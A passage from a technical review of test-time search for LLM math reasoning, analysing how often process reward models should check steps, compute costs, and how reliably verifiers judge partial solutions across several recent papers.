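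This example uses a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, and solutions of 12 steps with 40 tokens each, with B<sub>1</sub> = 16 and B<sub>2</sub> = 4. These values reproduce the costs in the paper's main results. At g = 3, the search runs four cycles. In each cycle, the generator writes 32 steps while extending and 64 while branching, and the search calls the verifier 64 times. The four cycles together take 384 written steps and 256 calls. Each written step takes 0.56 trillion FLOPs and each call takes 0.003 trillion, so the total is about 216 trillion. Beam search with the same B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> writes 768 steps, makes 768 verifier calls and uses 432 trillion FLOPs.

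At the other end of the scale, setting g to the length of the solution does not by itself turn the method into best-of-N, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. At g = 12 and otherwise the same settings, the generator writes 64 first steps, the verifier keeps 16, and the generator finishes those 16. This takes 240 steps and 135 trillion FLOPs, whereas best-of-64 takes 768 steps and 430 trillion FLOPs. It also produces 16 solutions instead of 64, and the verifier scores only the first steps. The formula gives the cost of best-of-64 only if B<sub>1</sub> is raised to 64 and B<sub>2</sub> is lowered to 1. Varying g therefore changes the number of alternatives as well as the frequency of checks.

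### Which intervals did best

Chen and colleagues varied g from 1 to 4 on MATH-500 and on 90 AIME problems from three years. They used three pairs of models:

| Generator | Verifier | Best interval on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 steps, at medium and large budgets |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7 billion parameters | 2 steps, at medium and large budgets |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 billion parameters | 1 step |

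They conclude that strong generators do best with infrequent checks and weak ones need frequent checks. This agrees with the simple model of a perfect verifier, where the best interval between checks grew as the error rate fell. But they compared only three pairs, and the Llama model differs from the other two in training and prompt as well as strength. It may also divide its reasoning differently. A step here is whatever text the generator writes between two blank lines, so an interval of two steps can cover different amounts of reasoning for different models.

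At small budgets, beam search with a check at every step was often the safest choice, but checking every two to four steps became more competitive as the budget grew. This fits the tests by Snell and colleagues, where beam search lost its lead over best-of-N at large budgets.

The evidence on difficulty is mixed. For each difficulty level of MATH, Chen and colleagues looked for the longest interval between checks that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of checking every step. The interval got shorter as problems got harder, and on the two hardest levels it was often only one or two steps at smaller budgets. They suggest that harder problems involve more errors and so need more frequent correction.

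However, the 95% rule exaggerates this trend. Suppose a longer interval lowers accuracy by 3 points at every difficulty level. An easy level that falls from 96% to 93% keeps 97% of its accuracy and meets the rule, but a hard level that falls from 50% to 47% keeps 94% and fails it.

On AIME, which is harder than most of MATH, the tendency was the opposite. With all three pairs of models, intervals longer than one step tended to do better at medium and large budgets, and the best interval was sometimes four steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that harder problems may benefit more from a broader search, or that the PRM's scores for individual steps may be less useful on AIME. If the second explanation is right, the best interval depends on how well the verifier can judge a given kind of problem, not just on how hard the problem is.

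### Accuracy and cost at 64 and 256 solutions

Chen and colleagues then used two rules to choose an interval for each difficulty level. One takes the longest interval that is at least as accurate as checking every step, to save computation. The other takes the most accurate interval. They applied each rule twice, once on 250 separate validation problems and once on the test problems themselves. The table shows results on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller verifier. One unit of compute is 36 billion FLOPs, so the 12,010 units for beam search equal the 432 trillion FLOPs in the worked example.

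| Method | Accuracy, 64 solutions | Cost | Accuracy, 256 solutions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 87.6% | 11,952 | 87.2% | 47,808 |
| Beam search | 87.0% | 12,010 | 88.8% | 48,042 |
| Diverse verifier tree search | 89.2% | 12,010 | 89.5% | 48,042 |
| Longest interval, chosen on validation problems | 88.6% | 5,543 | 90.4% | 28,189 |
| Most accurate interval, chosen on validation problems | 90.1% | 6,145 | 90.4% | 28,189 |
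| Longest interval, chosen on test problems | 89.2% | 5,393 | 90.7% | 21,572 |
| Most accurate interval, chosen on test problems | 90.1% | 5,844 | 90.8% | 22,775 |

The paper's headline claims are gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N, with more than 52% fewer FLOPs. The 3.6-point gain, at 256 solutions (90.8% against 87.2%), uses intervals chosen on the test problems. With intervals chosen on the validation problems, that gain falls to 3.2 points, and the FLOPs saving over beam search at the same budget falls from 53% to 41%. With the validation intervals, the gain over beam search still reaches 3.1 points at 64 solutions but is only 1.6 at 256.

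The gains also depend on the baseline. Diverse verifier tree search, which divides the budget among independent beam searches, comes within 0.9 points of the best validation result at both budgets, a gap of four or five problems out of 500. The best-of-N baseline may also be weak, because all methods used majority voting, according to the paper's appendix. If best-of-N did too, its results are close to those of a plain vote among independent solutions, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores might have done better.

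Both rules also depend on the problem's difficulty. MATH provides difficulty labels, but the difficulty of a user's question would have to be estimated, and the table does not count the compute this would take. The validation set has only 50 problems per level, so the choice of interval for each level is noisy.

With 64 solutions, the table's compute figure of 5,393 matches checking every four steps on four of the five difficulty levels and every three steps on the other. Under the rule for saving computation, those intervals were at least as accurate as checking every step, so the strong generator lost no accuracy from checking less often, even on the hardest levels. The need for frequent checks on those levels must therefore come mainly from smaller budgets or weaker generators.

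### Where the saving comes from

Going from g = 1 to g = 3 in the worked example saves 217 trillion FLOPs. By the paper's formula, nearly all of that (215 trillion) comes from writing half as many steps, and only 1.5 trillion comes from making a third as many verifier calls.

Beam search can save nearly the same amount by generating fewer alternatives. With 16 partial solutions and two next steps for each instead of four, it uses 6,005 units while still checking every step, compared with 5,995 for Variable Granularity Search with g = 3 and four alternatives. Chen and colleagues tested beam search with two alternatives in a separate experiment at equal FLOPs. It tended to beat the other combinations of g and B<sub>2</sub> at small and medium budgets, while at very large budgets all combinations performed similarly. The main table includes only beam search with four alternatives, so the savings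 it shows may come mostly from less branching.

The share for checking is small because the calculation counts each verifier call as one token and leaves out the text the verifier has to read. The next table recalculates the worked example in trillions of FLOPs, including the compute for reading everything except the text of the problem.

| | Beam search, g = 1 | g = 3 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
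| Writing | 430 | 215 | 430 |
| Checking, one token per call | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Checking, verifier with a cache | 92 | 42 | 92 |
| Checking, verifier without a cache | 599 | 169 | 92 |

Fewer checks account for about a fifth of the compute saved by a longer interval between verifier calls when there is a cache, and for two thirds when there isn't. Without a cache, beam search also uses more compute for checking than for writing.

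Other papers report verification overheads closer to the lower rows of this table. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives separate FLOPs for the generator and the verifier in ordinary beam search. With 3-billion-parameter generators, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used 84 to 88% of the total and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier used 23 to 30%, compared with the 0.5% that the formula gives in the worked example. For coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that choosing among several candidates at every step raised the total cost to 2.16 to 2.32 times the baseline. Chen and colleagues' own conference poster opens by stating that verification overhead is not negligible. Their time measurements support this, since longer intervals reduced the running time of both the generator and the verifier.

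The choice of α also affects another of their findings. When FLOPs were equal by their count, a 7-billion-parameter verifier called every two steps reached a higher peak accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier called at every step, though it did worse at small budgets. They conclude that with enough computation it is better to use a stronger verifier less often. With 16 partial solutions and four alternatives, their formula gives 274 trillion FLOPs for the large verifier and 432 trillion for the small one, so at an equal budget the system with the large verifier could keep over 50% more partial solutions. If both verifiers have a cache and read each new step once, the totals are 529 and 522 trillion, and that advantage disappears. The stronger verifier may still be the better choice, but in this experiment the system using it had more computation than the system with the small verifier.

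The same problem affects the value-guided search by Wang and colleagues, who also count a call as one token, so scoring appeared to take less than 1% of the generator's computation. A verifier of 1.5 billion parameters that reads everything a generator of the same size writes uses about as many FLOPs as the generator. Search and weighted voting still use about the same amount of computation if the verifier has a cache. Majority voting uses about half as much as either.

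### Varying the interval without changing the amount of text

A cleaner test of how often to call the verifier would hold the amount of generated text fixed. Wang and colleagues come close. Their generator writes two complete blocks for each path and the system keeps the one with the higher score, so the total number of tokens depends little on block length. They tried block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024. The longest is the generator's limit for a whole response, so at that setting the verifier picks the better of each pair of finished solutions before the final vote.

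Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three budgets Wang and colleagues tested, and shorter blocks did worse. Solutions from their search averaged about 11,000 tokens, so this interval gave roughly three checks per solution. The checks helped, since accuracy was lower when the search kept blocks at random and used the verifier only for the final vote. The result supports an intermediate interval more directly than Variable Granularity Search does, but it comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which is also one of the four competitions in their main results.

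The block length that worked best for Wang and colleagues was about 34 times the best interval in the other study, which was three steps of 40 tokens, or 120 tokens. Wang and colleagues' generator reasons at length and often corrects itself, so a short block may end before its value is clear. They also suggest that calling an imperfect verifier at every token can cause cascading errors. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) reports a similar effect at a much smaller scale. In dialogue and summarisation, calling the verifier every two or four tokens worked as well as calling it at every token, or better.

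Cheshmi and colleagues moved the check earlier, to partway through each step. In their version of beam search, the generator writes the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate step, the verifier scores these fragments, and the generator finishes only the highest-scoring quarter. The verifier still checks each candidate step once, but it reads less text, and the generator writes less that the system will discard.

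On MATH-500 with 64 candidates and the 7-billion-parameter verifier, the results were:

| Point of the check | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Total FLOPs (10<sup>18</sup>) | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Total FLOPs (10<sup>18</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the step | 58.8% | 536 | 51.4% | 202 |
| After 32 tokens | 55.6% | 355 | 47.2% | 189 |
| After 64 tokens | 59.3% | 263 | 51.2% | 185 |
| After 128 tokens | 66.1% | 195 | 51.3% | 139 |

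Cheshmi and colleagues summarise their results as a 1.4 to 9 times reduction in computation with no loss of accuracy. When the verifier checked after 32 tokens, though, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with both generators. Later checks preserved accuracy and also used fewer FLOPs. They attribute this to the verifier keeping more bad candidates after 32 tokens, which the generator then develops at length. Checking too early can therefore increase total computation, even though the verifier has less to read.

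In *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) disagree with Chen and colleagues, using their GRACE framework to predict that finer checking becomes better as the budget grows. Their evidence for this is weak, because their own results show the reverse on easy problems, where best-of-N reached 89.7% with 32 candidates and beam search 87.4%. Their algorithm also scores only complete solutions, so it never uses a check to steer the generator. And their formula for accuracy gives values above coverage, which is impossible for a method that selects among samples.

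In all of these experiments, the rule for when to check stays the same throughout each solution. Chen and colleagues call this a key limitation of their method, since the difficulty of the reasoning and the generator's confidence can change within a problem. They suggest adjusting the interval during generation, based on signals from the partial solution.

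## Measurements of how well verifiers judge unfinished reasoning

Adjusting the checks to a partial solution helps only if the verifier's score for it is informative. Search experiments test this indirectly, because a poor result could come from the scores, the search rule or the budget. Other studies compare the scores with human marks or with how the solutions ended.

### Two meanings of a step score

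A step score can estimate either whether a step is correct or the value of the partial solution, which is the generator's chance of finishing it correctly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call a verifier that estimates step correctness a PRM and one that estimates value a value model, though many researchers call both PRMs.

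A step's correctness and its value can disagree. In the bakery problem, the first three lines correctly find that 90 rolls were baked, 60 were sold in the morning and $120 was earned. If the generator forgets the half price in five of every eight attempts from here, the value is only 0.375, although every step so far is correct. Another sample, E, might read "half price" as half the rolls and, in step 4, count 15 rolls at $2 instead of 30 at $1. That step would be wrong, but the afternoon income would still be $30, so the generator would almost certainly reach the right profit of $105 and the value would be close to 1.

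Researchers label correctness by asking people to mark each step, as Lightman and colleagues did, or by having a language model mark it. They usually label value with the share of trial completions that reach the right answer, as Snell and colleagues did.

Trial completions need no human marking, but they produce noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions from each step and got the best results by labelling a step correct if at least one succeeded. Under that rule, E's wrong step would be labelled "correct". A correct start on a hard problem, with a true value of 0.1, would be labelled "wrong" 43% of the time, because all eight completions would fail that often.

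Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to predict how reliable its own score is. The PRM outputs an estimated value and a concentration, which is higher when the range of plausible values is narrower. An estimate of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.06 at a concentration of 50 and 0.20 at a concentration of 4. A rule that penalised uncertain steps beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model, in best-of-16 selection on four sets of problems for models that read images.

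### Choosing answers and finding errors

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each. They tested the PRMs with best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems and with ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, the verifier must identify that step or indicate that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

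| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completions, public data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Trial completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human marking | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human step labels located errors far more accurately than the others, with the least training data. It had no advantage in choosing answers, where all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can judge steps. Four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines the ranking, these PRMs worked much like ORMs.

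How a system should combine scores also depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which suits probabilities that each step is correct but not values, because each value already accounts for the rest of the solution. Values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95 describe a solution that is now very likely to succeed, but their product is 0.26. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on trial completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other PRMs.

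The labels were better after filtering the data to the roughly 40% of solutions for which the trial completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on labels filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting by 1.4 points in best-of-8.

The 72-billion-parameter version gives the clearest evidence for step labels. It chose among finished solutions about as well as an ORM of the same size (69.3% against 68.9%), but it scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while the ORM scored 38.9. Knowing where the first error is lets a system keep the steps before it and rewrite only the rest, which a single score for the whole solution doesn't allow.

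### Early steps and unfamiliar problems

Cinquin and colleagues, who found no significant gain from beam search over best-of-8, used the smaller of these PRMs. Near the end of a solution, they measured a correlation of about 0.5 between its scores and the correctness of the final answer. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was about 0.37. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in correctness that the scores account for, about 25% near the end and 14% ten steps earlier.

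Cinquin and colleagues suspect that the PRM's training did not teach it which early steps deserve credit for the outcome. Some decline is unavoidable, however, because even a perfect estimate of value would predict the final answer less well at step 2, when the outcome is less settled, than at step 12.

The correlation also appears to be computed across different problems, which would make the scores look more useful for search than they are. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A score that only separated easy problems from hard ones would have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness, but it would not help beam search, which has to choose between partial solutions to the same problem.

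The PRM's training covered GSM8K and MATH, and the correlation was considerably lower on other problem sets. The difference disappeared only at about 30 steps before the end, where the scores had little connection with the outcome on any problems. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found a similar limit with other models. On the target task, training on automatic step labels worked better than training on outcomes, but the benefit carried over poorly to other tasks.

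### Finding the first wrong step in harder work

ProcessBench consists mostly of solutions by models that are now weak. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a harder test from 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts graded all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier one or lacked sufficient justification. The F1 scores for finding the first error fell sharply:

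| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 verifiers, at 69.7. The weaker ones failed by accepting nearly every step, right or wrong, and a search gains little from checks that almost never find an error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) suggests that trained PRMs also tend to accept steps because positive labels dominate their training data. Even wrong solutions often contain many sound steps before the first decisive error.

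Longer reasoning improved the verifier's judgments of individual steps. The F1 score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict. Reliable checks on hard problems may therefore need long critiques, which take the most compute to repeat at every step.

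Newer models still make many mistakes when checking proofs. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 550 proofs written by GPT-4o. The best, GPT-5.4, correctly identified the first error, or reported that there was none, in 72% of the olympiad proofs and 75% of the university-level ones. It was better at judging whether a proof contained any error, which it did correctly for 88% of the olympiad proofs and 87% of the university-level ones.

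The FaithSieve system raises the exact figures to 81% and 85%. It splits each step into smaller inferences and checks the suspicious ones, partly with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Without this splitting, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 61%, below that of GPT-5.4 judging directly, possibly because a paragraph-sized step contains too much to judge reliably at once.

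*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgements on 888 proofs in advanced mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. *CatchBench* (2026) found similar results on records of failed AI agent runs, where GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the decisive mistake in 45 to 50% of runs when each step was cut to 1,500 characters.

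The best recent figures come from *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easiest parts of ProcessBench and gave it the reference solution with each one. The model found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly found no errors in 97 of 100 sound ones. This test was easier than steering a new solution, when a verifier has no reference to compare it with.

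The prompted judges in these tests also read finished work, so a contradiction in step 9 can expose a mistake in step 4. During a search, a verifier judging step 4 has only the first four steps. These results therefore likely overstate how well the same models would judge unfinished reasoning.

### Four verifiers across fourteen subjects

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares four verifiers on mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. The four are a scoring ORM, a scoring PRM, a written ORM and a written PRM. The written ORM assesses the whole solution, while the written PRM checks the steps in order and stops at the first one it judges wrong. A written verifier's score is the average probability of a positive verdict over 10 or 16 critiques.

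In mathematics, the scoring PRM chose better solutions than the scoring ORM. Both written verifiers beat both scoring ones, with the written ORM slightly ahead. On MMLU-Pro, the scoring PRM lost its advantage over the scoring ORM, and the written PRM did worse than the other three. The written ORM did best overall across five generators, and also did best on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both written verifiers clearly beat the scoring ones, and the written ORM beat the written PRM with one generator and matched it with the other.

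The researchers argue that PRM errors grow with the length of the reasoning. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the errors in the logarithms of the step scores add up. They prove that the expected squared error of this sum grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided that errors in nearby steps don't cancel out too much. For example, if each step score is typically off by 10% and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about 25% after 5 steps and by a factor of 2 after 50.

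The matching result for ORMs is less informative because it limits their error at any solution length only by assuming that the variation in that error has such a limit. Longer solutions could well be harder for ORMs to judge too. The theorem also doesn't directly describe the scoring PRM in the main experiments, which used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores.

The measurements partly support the argument. On MMLU-Pro, both PRMs became less accurate relative to the ORMs as solutions grew from one or two steps to 14 or more. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the verifier's gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the written PRM, −0.06 for the scoring PRM, 0.32 for the scoring ORM and 0.40 for the written ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant, so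 only the result for the written PRM is.

Label quality may matter as much as length. People labeled the steps in the mathematics data, while a language model labeled those in MMLU-Pro. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels, the scoring PRM got worse quickly but the written PRM did not.

The paper attributes the written PRM's problem to the filter used to choose its training critiques. The filter kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the labels at every step up to the first error. Critiques of long solutions rarely passed, so the PRM learned mainly from short ones. However, neither a looser filter nor new labels from a stronger model improved the results, so this explanation remains uncertain.

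The written ORM was also the slowest verifier, at 0.057 seconds per solution. The written PRM took 0.031 seconds, and each scoring verifier took 0.0005. In all these tests, the verifiers chose among finished solutions, so the results are evidence about how reliable combined step scores are, but not about whether acting on those scores early would help.

### Repaired mistakes and lucky answers

A generator can make a mistake, correct it and still reach the right answer. Many PRMs cannot recognize the correction because their training labels treat everything after the first error as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, labels every partial solution that contains an error as wrong, even if later steps correct it.

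*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* tests this on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. The PRMs were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the PRMs worse and the ORMs better. The ORMs' accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs weren't just recognising familiar answers.

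Zhang and colleagues use what appear to be the same solutions for the opposite purpose. They count 521 of them, 15.3% of the 3,400 in ProcessBench, and treat them as right answers reached by wrong reasoning. A verifier passes their test if it locates the mistake. Their own two PRMs did so in 54% and 58% of cases on average, and no other PRM they tried reached 40%.

A PRM that flags the mistake therefore fails one test and passes the other. Which test is appropriate depends on whether later steps repaired the mistake. Sample E never corrects its misreading, so a teacher would want the verifier to flag it. If the generator had written $60 for the afternoon and then corrected it to $30, rejecting the solution would discard good work. ProcessBench marks only the first error, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In Theron's experiments with four small models, 231 of 2,017 flawed solutions (11%)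 still reached the right answer.

More detailed labels can help. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the judge also reads what follows a step and marks the step wrong if later reasoning had to correct it. This gives a better label for the step, but a search also needs a signal that the corrected solution is now worth continuing. The experts in *AdvancedMathBench* separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, because the first error in a proof is often minor.

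Interrupting a correct solution can lead a model to a wrong answer, as well as using extra computation on a rewrite. Theron asked four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was still on track was 95 to 99.9%, so stated confidence was almost useless for detecting the error. Theron then replaced the stated confidence at that step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The 10% figure raised the recovery rate by 4 to 23 percentage points, but inserting it after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 23 points.

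If a correct warning helped as much as a false one hurt, warnings would have to be right more than half the time to help overall. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and falsely rejects 5% of correct ones. When the generator gets 10% of steps wrong, 64% of the warnings are right. When it gets 2% wrong, only 25% are. A verifier that helps a weak generator could therefore harm a strong one, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

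### Reasoning that the verifier cannot read

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that written solutions to hard problems leave out much of the thinking that produced them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates around one point in a set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. The task is to decide whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often.

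Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found the solution, which takes a few sentences and starts with a line that divides the points into two roughly equal groups. A verifier can easily confirm that such a line exists, but the first step gives little indication of why the line would help. To give that step a high value, the verifier would need some idea of the rest of the solution. Xiang and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how verifiers handle such steps.

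Some models reason at length in text hidden from the user and then return a short write-up. An outside verifier can check the steps of the write-up, but by then the model has done most of the computation. If it writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 500-token write-up, stopping the write-up at its first error saves less than 5% of the tokens. A developer with access to the hidden text could intervene earlier, but that text may include abandoned attempts and corrected mistakes, which PRMs trained to stop at the first error handle badly.

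## Experiments that choose which steps to check

Checking steps at a fixed interval does not distinguish routine arithmetic from the step where most solutions go wrong. Selective step checking distinguishes them with a signal that takes less effort to compute than the check itself.

The signal has to take less computation than the checks it lets the system skip. Suppose the signal takes c units of computation per step, a verifier call takes C, and the system checks a share f of the steps. The average per step is c + fC, compared with C for checking every step, so the system saves computation only if f is below 1 − c/C. If the signal takes a fifth as much computation as a check, the system has to skip more than a fifth of the checks to save any. It also must not miss too many mistakes in the steps it skips.

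### Filters, a ranking and a variable number of checks

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, by Shuhui Qu of Stanford University, combines rule-based filters, a learned ranking of candidate steps, and a number of checks that changes from one point in a solution to the next. The generator proposes each step in a fixed format, as an operation with its arguments, so a program can inspect the step before the verifier does. At each point, the system goes through the same cycle:

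1. The generator proposes several candidates for the next step.
2. One filter discards candidates that the program can't parse, that use undefined symbols, or that apply an operation to the wrong kind of expression. Another discards candidates that contradict a constraint the system has recorded.
3. A learned score ranks the remaining candidates.
4. The verifier accepts or rejects each of the top k.
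5. The system adds the best accepted step to the solution. If the verifier accepts none, the system tries again or backtracks.

Suppose the bakery solution has reached step 4, with 90 rolls baked and 60 sold in the morning. A candidate that multiplies the afternoon rolls by an undefined discount d fails the first filter. A candidate that sets the afternoon rolls to 40 fails the second, because 60 and 40 don't add up to 90. The candidates "30 rolls at $1" and "30 rolls at $2" pass both filters, so the system needs the ranking and the verifier to choose between them.

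The ranking score has two parts, and a lower score is better. The first part compares embeddings, the lists of numbers the generator uses to represent pieces of text, to estimate how far the solution would be from its goal after the step. The second part is a correction from a small network trained on pairs of candidates from the same point in a solution, one that the verifier accepted and one that it rejected. Producing those pairs requires the verifier to judge every candidate that passes the filters in a set of training runs, so the method uses many verifier calls before it saves any.

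The number of checks at each point is

k = k<sub>base</sub> × [1 + β(σ/σ̄ − 1)],

within a fixed minimum and maximum. Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores at that point, σ̄ is a reference value for it, and β sets how strongly k responds.

Qu tested the method on MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 1B as the generator and a PRM trained on trial completions as the verifier. The last four rows of the table add the parts of the method one after another:

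| Method | Verifier calls listed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | – | 30.6% |
| Best-of-64, weighted by verifier score | 64 | 42.4% |
| Majority voting, 64 solutions | 64 | 44.6% |
| Beam search, four paths kept | 64 | 51.8% |
| Check every candidate, no filters | 64 | 45.0% |
| Filters only | 58 | 47.6% |
| Filters and distance ranking, fixed k | 54 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

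With a 3-billion-parameter generator and a budget of 128, the full method reached 67.0%. On the hardest problems, the generator often proposed no correct step, and distributing the checks differently cannot fix that.

### What the comparison leaves open

The paper's abstract gives a 44% reduction in verifier calls, but going from 64 calls to 44.8 is a 30% reduction. The higher figure may come from dividing the difference by 44.8 instead of 64, which gives 43%.

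The table also lists majority voting with 64 calls, but it uses no verifier, so the count should be zero. It was still 2.2 points more accurate than best-of-64. Either the PRM's scores were inaccurate on complete solutions or the system combined them badly, so best-of-64 is a weak baseline here. Beam search is the stronger baseline, and the full method beat it by 3.4 points, or 17 of the 500 problems.

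The same number of calls can cover very different amounts of text. If a solution has ten steps, 64 calls on complete solutions cover 640 steps, while 64 calls on single candidate steps cover 64. The full method may therefore save far more computation compared with best-of-64 than the table shows. Qu writes that all methods had the same number of generations but doesn't say whether a generation is a step or a complete solution, so the comparison can't be converted into tokens or FLOPs.

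The formula for k has a more basic problem. If β is positive, it assigns more checks when the candidates' scores are further apart, but Qu argues that extra checks are worth more when many candidates are close. Suppose four candidates score 0.10, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 at one point, so that one is clearly ahead, and 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 at another, which is nearly a tie. The standard deviations are 0.23 and 0.03. With k<sub>base</sub> = 2, β = 1, σ̄ = 0.15 and a minimum of one check, the formula assigns three checks to the point with the clear favorite and one to the near-tie. A negative β would make the formula match Qu's argument, but the paper doesn't state the value of β, so we can't tell from the results which of the two rules works.

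The system may not need to choose k. If "best" in the last part of the cycle means highest-ranked, the system could check candidates in order of rank and stop at the first one accepted. This would add the same step to the solution as before, without using more calls.

The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of varying the number of checks either. Between the third and last of those four rows, the result improves from 51.8% to 55.2% with 17% fewer calls, and Qu credits this to the varying number of checks. But the full method also adds the trained correction to the ranking score, and either change could have produced the gain.

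It is also unclear why accuracy rises by 10 points when the system checks fewer candidates, since a system that checks every candidate gets all the verdicts that a selective one would get at the same point. One possible explanation is that the budget is capped, as the round figure of 64 suggests, and checking everything may use up the calls before the solution is finished. Another possibility is that the PRM wrongly accepts some bad steps, and the ranking keeps those steps from reaching it. In that case, the ranking works as a second verifier, and part of the gain comes from combining two verifiers rather than from choosing well which steps to check.

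The ranking also takes computation that the table doesn't count. If it scored the same 58 candidates that the filters let through, it saved about 13 verifier calls, so it reduced total computation only if scoring a candidate took less than 23% as much computation as a verifier call. Embedding a candidate solution with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about a seventh of the computation that a 7-billion-parameter PRM needs to read the same text, so the ranking would save a little computation with such a PRM. With a PRM as small as the generator, the ranking would use more computation than it saved.

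### What exact rules can remove

The filters are easier to justify because they take almost no computation. In the ablation they removed 9% of the calls and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough filter for mathematics and science problems. The generator picks from more than 120 permitted operations, and a program recalculates each result, checks the units and discards any step that fails. A PRM then scores only the steps that pass, so if a share ρ of the candidates fails, the PRM's work falls by the same share. The beam search considers 32 candidates at a time, so the PRM would score about 29 at ρ = 9% and about 22 at ρ = 30%.

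This saving shrinks as generators improve, because strong models rarely make errors in arithmetic or units. The remaining errors resemble step 4 of samples C and D, where "30 rolls × $2 = $60" has correct arithmetic and units but the wrong price. Zi and colleagues therefore trained their PRM on such mistakes. They used a language model to propose a different formula, or a different quantity with the same unit, and a program to recalculate the result so that the altered step still passed the filter. The training set has 140,000 of these wrong steps and as many correct ones.

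This kind of filter can rule a step out, but it can't show that a step is safe to leave unchecked. Its format also adds work that is easy to overlook, because another model must first extract the given quantities from the problem. This extraction fully succeeded in 95.2% of the cases tested. The filter also can't handle reasoning that doesn't fit the permitted operations.

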